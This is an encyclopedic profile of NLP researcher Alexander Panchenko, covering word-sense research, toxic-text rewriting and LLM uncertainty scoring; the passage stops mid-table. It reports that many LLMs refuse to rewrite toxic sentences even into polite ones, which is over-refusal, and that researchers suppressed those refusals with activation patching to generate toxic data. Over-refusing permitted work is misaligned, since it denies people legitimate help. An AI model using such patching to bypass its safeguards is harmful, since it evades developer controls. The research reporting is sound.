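# Alexander Panchenko: from computational semantics to the reliability of language models

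## Education and research on word meaning in Belgium and Germany, 2008 to 2019

Alexander Panchenko is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse and produce human language. Panchenko is a full professor at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) in Moscow and heads its Natural Language Processing Laboratory, according to Skoltech's *Aleksander Panchenko* page. Panchenko's earlier research, in Belgium and Germany, dealt mainly with the meaning of words.

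### Basic concepts

Most of Panchenko's work before 2019 was in computational lexical semantics, which studies how a program can represent what individual words mean. The field is older than large language models (LLMs), the best-known NLP systems today. An LLM is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and can therefore write and answer questions.

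A semantic relation is a link between the meanings of two words. "Gun" and "weapon" can serve as synonyms. "Predator" is a hypernym of "hawk", or a more general term for it. "Salmon" and "mackerel" are co-hyponyms, because both fall under the same general term. Such relations are useful because people use different words for the same thing, and a search program that looks only for the user's word will miss documents that use another.

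Many words also have more than one meaning, or word sense. A table, for example, can be a piece of furniture or a grid of figures. Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the right sense of a word in a given sentence. Word sense induction is the task of finding a word's senses from text or from graphs of related words, without a dictionary of senses. Researchers working on English can often rely on WordNet, a database in which lexicographers have grouped synonyms into sets called synsets, one for each sense. Most languages have no resource of comparable coverage and quality.

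### Education and the doctoral thesis

Panchenko's staff page at Universität Hamburg lists a 2008 graduation thesis at Bauman Moscow State Technical University, *Automatic Thesaurus Construction System*. A thesaurus in this sense is a collection of terms and the semantic relations between them. Panchenko continued to work on the same problem in a doctorate at the Université catholique de Louvain (UCLouvain) in Belgium, supervised by Cédrick Fairon and Andrey Philippovich.

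In the doctoral thesis *Similarity measures for semantic relation extraction* (2013), Panchenko sought to improve the precision and coverage of similarity measures, which are formulas that score how close two words are in meaning. The motivation was practical, since existing word resources often lack the vocabulary that a system needs, and many projects cannot afford to build new ones by hand. Programs that extract relations automatically were cheaper but less precise. After a large comparison of existing techniques, Panchenko proposed four new measures. One significantly outperformed the baselines, and the other three performed about as well as the best techniques of the time. The thesis abstract does not name the best measure or give its scores, but two papers from 2012 contain detailed results from the same research.

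In the earlier stage of that work, Panchenko (2012), in *A Study of Heterogeneous Similarity Measures for Semantic Relation Extraction*, compared 34 measures. Some calculate the distance between two words in WordNet, some count how often a search engine finds both words in one document, and some compare dictionary or encyclopedia definitions. Others look at the contexts in which each word occurs in a large body of text. For a measure of this last kind, Panchenko represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers, with one number for each context feature. "Cat", for instance, gets a feature for being the object of "catch". Each number shows how much more often the word and the feature occur together than chance would predict:

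log [ P(word, feature) / (P(word) × P(feature)) ]

The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is high when the words share many typical contexts.

Panchenko argued for combining the sources of information because they have different strengths and tend to supply different relations. WordNet is precise but limited to the words its editors entered, while text and the web cover nearly everything, with more errors. A WordNet measure may link "salmon" to "seafood", while a text-based measure links it to "mackerel".

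Panchenko and Morozova (2012), in *A Study of Hybrid Similarity Measures for Semantic Relation Extraction*, tested such combinations systematically, with 16 single measures and eight ways of merging their scores. The strongest combination used 15 of the measures and a logistic regression, a statistical model that learns a weight *w* for each measure's score *s*:

combined score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w₁₅s₁₅

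The main test set, BLESS, contains 200 nouns, each with a list of related words and a list of random ones. A good measure ranks the related words first. Among the 20% of words ranked closest, the best single measure was right in 95.3% of cases (precision) and the combination in 98.7%. Among the closest 50%, the best single measure found 77.2% of all true relations (recall) and the combination 81.8%. On a second set, which tested synonyms, the combination raised precision from 95.9% to 98.4% and recall from 76.3% to 81.9%.

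These percentages make the real task look easier than it is, because about half of the candidate words in each test were true relations, so random guessing already scores about 50%. In the paper on 34 measures, Panchenko warned against treating such scores as performance on an open vocabulary, where nearly all pairs of words are unrelated. The logistic regression also had an advantage over plain averaging because it learned from relations of the same kind as those in the test, although Panchenko and Morozova never split the relations of a single noun between training and testing. Simple averages did better when scores were compared with human ratings of similarity. On 353 rated word pairs, an average of eight measures reached a correlation of 0.740, against 0.690 for the regression and 0.600 for the best single measure. Their conclusion that the regression also best matched human judgement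 does not fit these figures.

The work also produced Serelex, a search engine for semantically related words that draws on phrase patterns. From "such diverse occupations as doctors, engineers and scientists", for example, a program can infer that "occupation" is a hypernym of "doctor" and "engineer", and that "doctor" and "engineer" are co-hyponyms. In the same years Panchenko worked with colleagues in Louvain on recognising child sexual abuse media on file-sharing networks from their filenames.

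### Social network data after the doctorate

After the thesis, Panchenko worked for a time with data from Facebook and VKontakte (VK), the largest Russian-language social network. *Text Analysis of Social Networks* (Panchenko, 2014), a set of slides for a conference in Kharkiv that October, lists both Digital Society Laboratory LLC and UCLouvain as affiliations. In a later version of the talk, with the same title, Panchenko acknowledges the same company. Neither set of slides gives a job title or the dates of the post.

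With Andrey Teterin, Panchenko trained a classifier that inferred a user's gender from their full name, using word endings, three-letter sequences and dictionaries of names. It was right for 95.7% of names, against 63.8% for a simple set of rules. With Dmitry Babaev and Sergei Objedkov, he matched people's VK profiles to their Facebook profiles. For each VK user, the program retrieved Facebook users with similar names, then ranked them by how many of their friends had names similar to those of the VK user's friends, giving rare names more weight. The method matched 644,334 profiles, with an expected precision of 98% and recall of 54%. In his slides, Panchenko lists marketing, search and security as applications.

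### The posts in Darmstadt and Hamburg

In May 2014, Chris Biemann, then at the Technische Universität (TU) Darmstadt, advertised two postdoctoral jobs on a new project, JOIN-T (Joining Ontologies and Semantics Induced from Text), in *Two post-doctoral researcher positions in Mannheim and Darmstadt* (Biemann, 2014). The project aimed to connect large, hand-organised knowledge bases with what programs can learn about word meaning from text. Biemann led it jointly with Simone Paolo Ponzetto of the University of Mannheim. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded it from 2014 to 2019, according to DFG's *Joining graph- and vector-based sense representations for semantic end-user information access*.

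Universität Hamburg's *JOIN-T* page lists Panchenko as the postdoctoral researcher in Darmstadt. The post probably began between October 2014, when the Kharkiv slides still showed Panchenko's earlier affiliations, and 2015, by which time Panchenko was supervising a master's thesis in Darmstadt. Panchenko later followed the group to the University of Hamburg, and papers list both Panchenko and Biemann there by April 2017. Zierke (2019), in *Language Technology Group (LT)*, announced on 1 April 2019 that Panchenko had left to become an assistant professor at Skoltech.

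Stefano Faralli was the project's other postdoctoral researcher. Biemann, Faralli, Panchenko and Ponzetto co-wrote much of the work published in these years, so it is difficult to attribute particular ideas to any one of them. One joint paper, *A Framework for Enriching Lexical Semantic Resources with Distributional Semantics* (2017), shows their common plan. A program first finds the senses of a word in text as clusters of words, such as "rat", "rodent" and "monkey" for the animal sense of "mouse", and then links each cluster to the matching entry in a hand-made resource.

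Panchenko also continued his research on Russian. He regularly worked with Nikolay Arefyev of Moscow State University and Dmitry Ustalov of Ural Federal University, including on RUSSE, a series of shared tasks in which research teams test their systems on the same data. In the 2018 edition, 18 teams submitted 383 models for finding the senses of Russian words.

### SenseGram: senses from word vectors

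By the mid-2010s most NLP systems represented words as embeddings, which are short, dense vectors learned from the contexts in which words appear, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. A standard embedding has one vector per word, so it blends all the word's senses. SenseGram separates them. Pelevina, Arefyev and colleagues described the method in *Making Sense of Word Embeddings* (2017). They had first presented it at a workshop in 2016, where it won the best paper award. Maria Pelevina was the main contributor and wrote a master's thesis on the subject in Darmstadt, supervised by Panchenko and Biemann. Arefyev was the co-author from outside the Darmstadt group.

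The method starts from the 200 words whose vectors are closest to the target word. It links two of these neighbours when they are also close to each other, leaving out the target itself. It then splits the resulting graph into clusters with Chinese Whispers, an algorithm Biemann had developed earlier. In each round, every word takes the most common label among the words it is linked to, until groups form. The number of senses does not have to be set in advance. The vector of each sense is a weighted average of the word vectors in its cluster, with more weight on words closer to the target.

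The ordinary embedding of "table" has "tray", "diagram", "bucket" and "brackets" among its neighbours. After the split, one sense vector lies near "column" and "grid" and the other near "stool" and "bowl". To decide which sense a word has in a sentence, the program averages the vectors of the most informative surrounding words and picks the sense vector nearest to that average. In "They bought a table and chairs for kitchen", the most informative words are "chairs" and "kitchen".

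On a standard test from 2013, SenseGram performed about as well as the best competing systems that use no hand-labelled examples, but did not consistently beat them. Pelevina and colleagues also reported that none of these systems, including their own, beat the rule of always choosing a word's most frequent sense, except on a test set in which they had given every sense the same number of sentences. The induced senses were part of the problem. Contributors to a crowdsourced sense inventory had distinguished four senses of "table", including those in "negotiating table" and "water table", while SenseGram found only the furniture and data senses.

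Clusters can also contain words that do not belong there. *Word Sense Disambiguation for 158 Languages using Word Embeddings Only* (2020) deals with this noise by subtracting one word's vector from another's. For example, subtracting "Java" from "python" gives a vector whose nearest word is "snake", so "Java" and "snake" mark two different senses of "python". Only pairs in which both words are neighbours of "python" enter the graph.

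### The case for interpretable senses

A word sense represented only as a vector is hard for a person to check. Hand-made resources come with definitions, examples and pictures, but someone has to write or select each of these. *Unsupervised Does Not Mean Uninterpretable* and *Unsupervised, Knowledge-Free, and Interpretable Word Sense Disambiguation*, both published in 2017 with Panchenko as first author, argued that a system can produce readable senses without hand-made material. The second paper presents a working system with a public demonstration. Panchenko and colleagues described it as the first system to be unsupervised, knowledge-free and interpretable.

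The solution was to automatically attach information that people can read to each induced sense. *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018), an independent survey, describes two kinds in Panchenko's work: hypernyms, such as the label "animal" for a cluster of animals, and images that illustrate the meaning. The survey also cites a 2016 paper in which Panchenko mapped induced senses to the entries of an existing resource. This mapping restores the clear definitions but also a known weakness of hand-made inventories, which may lack an entry for a new sense that appears in text.

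Automatic labels can only be as accurate as the clusters they are based on. In *Improving Hypernymy Extraction with Distributional Semantic Classes* (2017), Panchenko, Ustalov and colleagues give the example of an animal sense of "Python" linked to both snakes and cars. To remove such senses, they clustered the words related to each sense a second time and discarded the sense if fewer than 80% of those words fell into its own group.

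### Watset: synsets from a graph of synonyms

Clusters of the SenseGram type also fall short of synsets in a more basic way, because they mix synonyms with hypernyms, co-hyponyms and even opposites, and the same sense can appear in the clusters of several words. *Watset* (Ustalov, Panchenko and Biemann, 2017) avoided this mixture by starting from synonyms that people had already collected in dictionaries such as Wiktionary. Ustalov, the first author, had been a visiting researcher in Biemann's group in 2016 on a grant for this kind of work.

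Dictionary synonyms can connect unrelated meanings through an ambiguous word. For example, a dictionary gives both "streambank" and "banking company" as synonyms of "bank", so in a graph that links every pair of synonyms, the river and finance terms are only two steps apart. An ordinary clustering algorithm assigns each word to exactly one group, so it must either put "bank" with one meaning and lose the other, or merge the two groups into one false synset.

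Watset removes the bridge before it forms the groups:

1. It builds the graph of synonyms and gives each link a weight, the similarity of the two words' embeddings.
2. It takes the neighbours of "bank", leaves out "bank" itself, and clusters what remains. Without the bridge, the river words and the finance words separate. Each cluster defines one sense: bank¹, bank² and so on. The program does the same for every other word in the graph.
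3. It works out which senses belong together. The cluster for one sense of "bank" may contain "building", which has several senses too. The program compares the words in that cluster with the words in the cluster of each sense of "building", and selects the sense with the greatest overlap.
4. It draws a new graph in which the nodes are senses instead of words. "Bank" now appears as several separate nodes.
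5. It clusters this second graph as a whole. Each resulting group is a synset, and "bank" can belong to more than one.

In step 3, the program chooses a sense for each word *u* in ctx(*s*), the cluster of words that defines the sense *s*. It picks the sense *u′* with the highest value of cos(ctx(*s*), ctx(*u′*)). This step comes from a 2016 paper by Faralli, Panchenko, Biemann and Ponzetto, and it makes the final clustering possible. Earlier methods of sense induction stopped after step 2, with a separate list of senses for each word and no connection between the lists.

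Ustalov and colleagues compared the method with five other clustering algorithms on two English and two Russian resources. They split every synset into pairs of synonyms and counted how many pairs matched the reference. The F-score in the table combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Reference resource | Watset | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet (English) | 0.327 | 0.314 (Markov Clustering) |
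| BabelNet (English) | 0.343 | 0.339 (Markov Clustering) |
| YARN (Russian) | 0.430 | 0.420 (Markov Clustering) |
| RuWordNet (Russian) | 0.178 | 0.210 (MaxMax) |

Watset came first on three of the four reference resources, by small margins, but was behind both MaxMax and Markov Clustering on RuWordNet. Ustalov and colleagues reported each method's best-scoring settings for each resource. This somewhat favours Watset, which has more settings to try because it combines two clustering algorithms.

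The scores are low in absolute terms. Ustalov and colleagues explain, mostly convincingly, that the input dictionaries and the reference resources contain different words. When they scored one hand-made Russian resource against the other, YARN reached only 0.163 on RuWordNet, less than Watset did. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean bad synsets, and the examples in the paper look sensible. One synset contains "gullet", "throat" and "food pipe", and another contains "microwave meal", "ready meal", "TV dinner" and "frozen dinner". The method does depend on how complete its dictionaries are. If a synonym pair is missing, a synset may come out too small or split in two.

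The procedure works on any graph, and the longer journal version, *Watset* (2018), applies it to semantic frames as well as synonyms. A semantic frame describes a type of event or situation and its participants.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes a new vector for a word each time it occurs, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) is about disambiguating word senses with these newer vectors. It cites both SenseGram and the interpretable system of 2017.

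## Posts at Skoltech and AIRI, and the rewriting of toxic text

In spring 2019, Panchenko joined Skoltech, an international graduate university of science and technology founded in 2011. He continued his research on word meaning there. In *TaxoLLaMA* (2024), for example, Moskvoretskii, Panchenko and colleagues trained an LLM on WordNet and reported the best results to date on 11 of 16 tests of word relations. His group also began to study harmful language, and most of its early work in this area came from a partnership with a telephone company.

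### Academic posts and honours

Skoltech promoted Panchenko from assistant to associate professor between July 2021 and September 2022. Skoltech's press release *Neural model seeks ‘inappropriateness’ to reduce chatbot awkwardness* (2021) gives the earlier title, and *Daryna Dementieva* (2022), Skoltech's notice of a doctoral defence on 30 September 2022, gives the later one. Panchenko became a full professor between May 2025, when Skoltech's *Faculty* page still listed Panchenko as an associate professor, and February 2026, when Skoltech's list had the new title.

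Panchenko's second institution is AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Moscow, which conducts basic and applied research and says it aims to build universal AI systems. Its chief executive, Ivan Oseledets, also heads a laboratory at Skoltech. In AIRI's *Annual report* for 2023, Oseledets welcomed Panchenko as the new head of its NLP group, listed among the research groups as Computational Semantics. Panchenko and the group also appear in the 2024 report. It is unclear whether he still holds the post in 2026.

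On 20 February 2026, Skoltech (2026) announced that Panchenko and three other members of its AI Center had received letters of appreciation from the Russian government for their contributions to the development of AI in Russian science. The other three were Oseledets, Evgeny Burnaev and Alexander Korotin. The announcement does not link Panchenko's letter to any particular research.

A month later, Skoltech reported on a joint project with Sberbank and AIRI in *Russian researchers have found a way to optimize AI models* (2026). The project deals with systems that look up documents and pass them to an LLM along with the user's question. Long documents take a lot of computation to process, so some systems first compress them into a small number of vectors. Too much compression destroys the information the answer depends on. The researchers trained a small classifier to examine the compressed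 text before the LLM receives it. If the classifier detects a loss of meaning, the system can go back to the full text or search for other documents. Sberbank has used the method in its assistant GigaChat.

Panchenko spoke for the project in the press release, calling it "our study", and explained that checking before the LLM runs saves computation. The release omits who designed the classifier and what its error rates were. It identifies Panchenko only by his Skoltech post, although AIRI was a partner.

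### The laboratory with MTS

Mobile TeleSystems (MTS), one of Russia's largest telecommunications companies, began funding two NLP projects at Skoltech around 2020 through a joint laboratory, according to Skoltech's *News* page. Panchenko headed the laboratory. MTS had a commercial interest in rewriting toxic text, because a chatbot that learns from online text may insult customers.

One of the laboratory's first projects was about messages that are risky for a company without being rude. Panchenko's example was a chatbot that politely discusses the best ways to commit suicide. With advice from MTS's public relations and legal staff, the researchers drew up a list of 18 sensitive topics, including politics, religion and crime. Russian speakers picked out sentences on these topics from two websites, and a classifier trained on their choices found more such sentences. Other workers then judged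 whether each message would harm the reputation of the company behind it.

The project produced about 163,000 sentences labelled as appropriate or inappropriate, and about 33,000 labelled by topic. Skoltech reported that a neural network trained on them agreed with the human labels in 89% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test sentences were inappropriate, because if few were, a program that approved everything would also score well. The labels also cover something narrower than harm, since the workers were considering a company's reputation rather than the reader.

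When social networks detect a rude or abusive message, they usually delete it or block the user. Text detoxification is a milder option, in which a program rewrites the message in neutral language while keeping its content. For example, "This stupid service never works" might become "This service never works".

Panchenko described two uses for rewriting toxic text in *AI-Based Profanity Editor*, a page by MTS's subsidiary MTS AI. A company can clean up its chatbot's replies, or a website can suggest a politer wording before a user posts a comment. Panchenko argued that the second use "does not impact the freedom of expression". This is reasonable as long as the user can reject the suggestion, but it would not hold for a platform that replaced people's words automatically.

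Four researchers besides Panchenko did much of the work:

- Daryna Dementieva led the detoxification project as a research engineer from March 2021 to March 2022, according to Dementieva's CV, and wrote a doctoral thesis on harmful multilingual text under Panchenko's supervision. Dementieva moved to the Technical University of Munich in 2022 and has continued the work there, leading international competitions in multilingual detoxification in 2024 and 2025.
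- Varvara Logacheva worked on both the inappropriate messages and the detoxification data, and was first author of the main paper on collecting rewrites from crowd workers.
- David Dale, a research engineer at the joint laboratory, was first author of the 2021 paper on detoxification methods for English.
- Daniil Moskovskiy worked on detoxification across languages and later led the research on replacing crowd workers with LLMs.

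### How researchers score a rewrite

A good rewrite has to meet three conditions at once, and the group's papers generally measure each with a separate program.

Neutral style (STA, for style transfer accuracy) is the share of rewrites that a toxicity classifier labels as neutral. Preserved meaning (SIM) is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the original sentence and the rewrite. Fluency (FL) is the share of rewrites that another classifier accepts as well-formed sentences.

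It is easy to do well on one or two of these measures. A program that copies "This stupid service never works" unchanged preserves the meaning perfectly, and one that always answers "Have a nice day" is always neutral and fluent. Researchers therefore multiply the three scores for each sentence and average the products over all *n* sentences:

J = (1/n) × Σ [ STA(yᵢ) × SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) × FL(yᵢ) ]

Here *x* is the original and *y* the rewrite. STA and FL are 1 or 0 for a single sentence, so a rewrite that is ungrammatical or still toxic contributes nothing.

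J multiplies the three scores for each sentence before averaging across sentences, and this order matters. Suppose that a program copies one toxic sentence and answers a second with a polite but unrelated remark that has a similarity of 0. Its average scores are 0.5 for style, 0.5 for meaning and 1 for fluency, which multiply to 0.25. J is 0, which is the right result because neither rewrite is useful.

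### Two methods that need no paired examples

The obvious way to train a detoxification program is to show it many toxic sentences, each paired with a neutral version, but in 2021 no sizeable collection of such pairs existed. In *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, Dale, Voronov and colleagues proposed two methods that need only separate collections of toxic and neutral text.

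The first, ParaGeDi, starts with a paraphraser, a model that restates a sentence in other words. A paraphraser on its own tends to restate an insult as another insult, so a second, smaller language model steers it. The smaller model has learned how probable a piece of text is in toxic writing and in neutral writing. If both styles are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule turns these two probabilities into the chance that a text is neutral:

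P(neutral | text) = P(text | neutral) / [ P(text | neutral) + P(text | toxic) ]

The program writes its paraphrase one token at a time. For each possible next token *v*, it multiplies the paraphraser's probability by the chance that the text will still be neutral once *v* is added:

score(v) = P_paraphraser(v) × P(neutral | text so far + v)^w

The exponent *w* sets how strongly the smaller model influences the choice of words. Suppose the text so far is "This", and the paraphraser gives "stupid" a probability of 0.5 and "service" 0.3. If the smaller model puts the chance of neutral text at 0.05 with "stupid" and 0.9 with "service", then with *w* = 1 the scores are 0.025 and 0.27, so the program writes "service".

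The second method, CondBERT, edits the original sentence instead of writing a new one. A simple classifier gives each word a weight for how strongly it signals toxicity, and the program hides the words with high weights. BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words, proposes replacements that fit the context. The program ranks these higher if they are close in meaning to the hidden word and lower if they are toxic. Earlier systems of this kind replaced one token with exactly one other, but Dale and colleagues let BERT insert several, so a single rude word can become a longer neutral phrase.

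Both methods beat the earlier systems that Dale and colleagues tested, but they fail in different ways. ParaGeDi can restructure a sentence whose whole phrasing is hostile, but it risks changing the meaning. CondBERT leaves most of the sentence alone, so it keeps the content but helps little when the insult is not in any particular word. A Russian example on MTS AI's page shows the problem. The program replaced a vulgar name for the reader with "author", but the result, "You're crazy, author!", is still an insult.

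### ParaDetox: rewrites by crowd workers

The next step was to create the missing pairs. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, hired workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka to rewrite toxic English sentences from existing collections of online comments. Crowd workers are quick and cheap, but some misunderstand the task or do it carelessly. The researchers could not check thousands of rewrites themselves, so they split the job into three tasks and had workers check one another:

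1. A worker rewrites a toxic sentence so that it is no longer toxic and keeps its content. The worker can also mark the sentence as impossible to rewrite.
2. Other workers see the original and the rewrite, and decide whether the two have close meanings.
3. Further workers see the rewrite and decide whether it is still toxic.

In the second and third tasks, people checked whether a rewrite preserved the original meaning and was neutral in style. Two of the three automatic measures use classifiers to assess the same qualities. Only rewrites that passed both human checks entered the dataset. The final English set has 19,766 rewrites of 11,939 toxic sentences, or about 1.7 per sentence.

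Some messages have no content apart from the insult, so any polite version would change their meaning. People could refuse to rewrite these in the first task, and ParaDetox leaves them out. A program trained on it has seen only sentences that someone managed to rewrite. Good scores on this data are therefore weak evidence of how the program would handle the worst messages on a real platform.

Logacheva and colleagues trained several models on the pairs, and all of them did much better than the best methods that work without pairs, including the two from 2021. The group's public English model is a version of BART, a neural network that generates one text from another, and its Russian counterpart uses ruT5, a similar network. The 2022 RUSSE shared task was the first competition in Russian detoxification. According to Dementieva's CV, an MTS AI chatbot also used results of the project.

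### Other languages, and LLMs in place of workers

Collecting pairs this way for every language would be slow. In *Exploring Cross-lingual Text Detoxification with Large Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Moskovskiy, Dementieva and Panchenko tested whether a multilingual model could learn detoxification from English pairs and then apply it to Russian. The models could handle several languages when they had training pairs in each, but they failed in a language for which they had none. AIRI's report for 2023 describes later work on a related task, translating and detoxifying a message in one step.

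Each new language therefore needed its own data. In *MultiParaDetox* (2024), Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko adapted the three crowd tasks so that researchers could repeat them in potentially any language. They again found that models trained on paired examples did best, outperforming even LLMs that had not been trained for the task.

LLMs looked like a cheaper source of such examples, but developers train them to avoid offensive material, and many models refuse to rewrite a toxic sentence even to make it polite. In *LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation?*, Moskovskiy, Pletenev and Panchenko (2024) suppressed these refusals with activation patching, which changes the numbers inside a neural network while it runs. They had open LLMs rewrite the toxic sentences of ParaDetox and trained a detoxification model on the results. It did about as well on automatic measures as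 a model trained on the human rewrites, and people who compared the outputs preferred it.

*SynthDetoxM* (2025), by Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, extended the idea to German, French, Spanish and Russian. The researchers had nine open LLMs rewrite toxic sentences from existing datasets, with a few examples of good rewrites in each prompt. They used programs to score the results for neutral style and similarity to the original, and kept the best, producing a dataset of 16,000 pairs. Models trained on it outperformed models trained on the human-written MultiParaDetox data, even when training data was limited. The SynthDetoxM models also outperformed all the LLMs the researchers tested directly.

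This is good evidence that LLMs can take over the rewriting. However, the programs that selected the training pairs measure much the same qualities as the programs that score the finished models, so some of the advantage over human data may come from learning what the scoring programs rate highly.

In SynthDetoxM, people had written the toxic half of each pair. In a paper subtitled *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had language models write it instead. They used patched versions of the Llama 3 and Qwen models to write toxic counterparts to neutral sentences from ParaDetox and from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Detoxification models trained on this material did consistently worse than models trained on human data, by up to 30% on the joint score.

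The researchers traced the failure to vocabulary. The LLMs used the same small set of insults, while people are abusive in many more ways, so much of the abuse in the test was missing from the models' training data. This is compatible with the results of SynthDetoxM. A detoxification program has to recognise nearly every kind of insult but needs only one acceptable way to say the same thing politely, so a narrow range of expression does far more damage in the toxic half of the data than in the neutral half.

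### Doubts about the automatic scores

Most of these comparisons depend on classifiers and similarity programs, which make mistakes. A toxicity classifier may react to swear words but miss a polite sneer. A similarity program may give a high score to a rewrite that drops "never" from "This service never works", even though this turns the complaint into praise.

Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human judgements in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (2022). The two were only weakly correlated, and the automatic scores tended to be less reliable for the better systems. This is a problem because researchers rely on the scores most to choose between good systems.

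Protasov, Babakov, Dementieva, Panchenko and colleagues (2025) returned to the problem in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, which covers nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Amharic. They tested newer scoring models, some inspired by machine translation research, and LLMs acting as judges. Until such measures agree closely with human judgments, a small lead on the joint score is weak evidence that one detoxification system is better than another. In the 2024 study of LLM rewrites, the human comparison is stronger evidence than the automatic scores. The drop of up to 30% with LLM-written insults is less likely to be noise than a difference of one or two points.

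## Measuring when a language model is likely to be wrong, 2021 to 2026

From 2021 Panchenko also co-wrote a series of papers on uncertainty quantification, which means computing a score for how likely a model's output is to be wrong. If the score is too high, a system can abstain, withholding its answer and passing the question to a person. This matters most where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine, and AIRI has reported that a medical system in Moscow clinics uses this technology.

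Panchenko did most of this research as part of a larger team. Artem Shelmanov and Maxim Panov, both later at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, took part from the start. One of them is usually listed as the last author, a place that often goes to the senior researcher, while Panchenko is typically listed in the middle. Artem Vazhentsev and Ekaterina Fadeeva were first authors of several of the main papers, and Timothy Baldwin and Preslav Nakov of MBZUAI joined later.

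### From labels to free text

The early papers dealt with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels such as "toxic" and "neutral". A well-tested way to find doubtful cases is to train several versions of a classifier and see where they disagree, but this requires storing and running all of them. In *How Certain is Your Transformer?* (2021), Shelmanov, Panov, Panchenko and three colleagues looked for uncertainty scores for BERT-type models that need less storage and computation.

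In 2023 Vazhentsev, Panchenko and others presented a hybrid method that ranks texts by two signals and merges the rankings. The first is ambiguity, measured by how close together the label probabilities are. The second is difference from the training data, measured by how far the text's vector lies from those of the training texts.

Free text is harder to score, mainly because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris" a probability of 0.3 each. No single answer looks likely, but together they give the same fact a probability of 0.9. A long answer can also be partly true and partly false, and an early mistake can make later mistakes look probable because they are consistent with it.

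### The LM-Polygraph library and benchmark

By 2023 researchers had proposed many confidence scores for free text, but had tested them on different data and with different measures. Fadeeva, Roman Vashurin and colleagues brought the methods together in a Python library, which they described in *LM-Polygraph* (2023). A demonstration website showed a confidence score next to each answer in a chat.

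Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, then ran a much larger comparison, which appeared in a journal in 2025. The methods fall into four families:

- Information-based methods use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The simplest, maximum sequence probability, multiplies them and subtracts the product from 1.
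- Sample-diversity methods have the model answer the same question several times and measure how far the answers differ. Semantic entropy, for example, first groups answers that mean the same and then measures how evenly the probability is spread over the groups.
- Density-based methods measure how far the input lies from the training data.
- Reflexive methods ask the model how sure it is, or whether its answer is true.

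Some methods need the model's token probabilities or other internal values. Others need only the text it generates, so they also work with commercial models that provide only text.

The benchmark covers question answering, school mathematics, translation and summarisation, along with the fact-checking of generated biographies. For all but the biographies, Vashurin and colleagues used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The program removes the most uncertain answers step by step and records the average quality of the rest. If the score is any good, quality rises as answers drop out. PRR compares the area under this curve with the areas for random removal and for an ideal order, in which the worst answers go first:

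PRR = (A_method − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

For example, if the area is 0.80 for the method, 0.70 for random removal and 0.90 for the ideal order, PRR is (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.5. A method that scores 0 does no better than random removal.

The best method depended heavily on the length of the answer. The table gives PRR for two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, across all tasks combined. SAR and DegMat are sample-diversity methods. SAR gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning, and DegMat averages the similarity between all pairs of answers.

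| Method | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| DegMat | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

For short answers, the method that needs the least computation is hard to beat, and Vashurin and colleagues criticise earlier studies for leaving it out of their comparisons. For long answers, it helps to generate several and compare their meanings. Pure density methods did badly on nearly every task, but the hybrid method of 2023 had the best result on school mathematics with Stable LM, scoring 0.50 against 0.45 for the next method.

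Asking these small models about their own answers was mostly useless. The larger GPT-4o-mini did better when it had to state its confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the best version of this approach reached 0.44, while no sample-diversity method exceeded 0.32. Sample-diversity methods still did better on the other two question sets.

PRR also has the weaknesses of whatever program measures answer quality. On summaries by Stable LM, one information-based method scored 0.61 when quality was measured by word overlap with a reference summary, and 0.04 when it was measured by agreement in content. The detoxification researchers had the same difficulty with their automatic scores.

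### Claim Conditioned Probability

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) introduced Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*. The method scores each claim separately, so that someone reading a generated biography, for example, can see which sentences to doubt. It is based on the observation that a model can be uncertain about which kind of fact to mention next, how to word it, and what the fact is, but only the last kind of uncertainty bears on whether the claim is true.

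To isolate it, the program takes the ten most probable words at each position, puts each in place of the word the model wrote, and has a second, smaller model compare the two versions. If the new version implies the original, the words mean the same. If it contradicts the original, the alternative is a rival answer to the same question. If it does neither, it belongs to a different kind of claim, and the program ignores it. The score of a word is then:

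CCP = P(same meaning) / [ P(same meaning) + P(contradiction) ]

Suppose that a model has written "She was born in 1958". The table shows the chosen year and three alternative tokens, with invented probabilities.

| Token | Invented probability | Compared with "1958" |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 0.4 | same meaning |
| 1959 | 0.1 | contradiction |
| Michigan | 0.3 | neither |
| August | 0.2 | neither |

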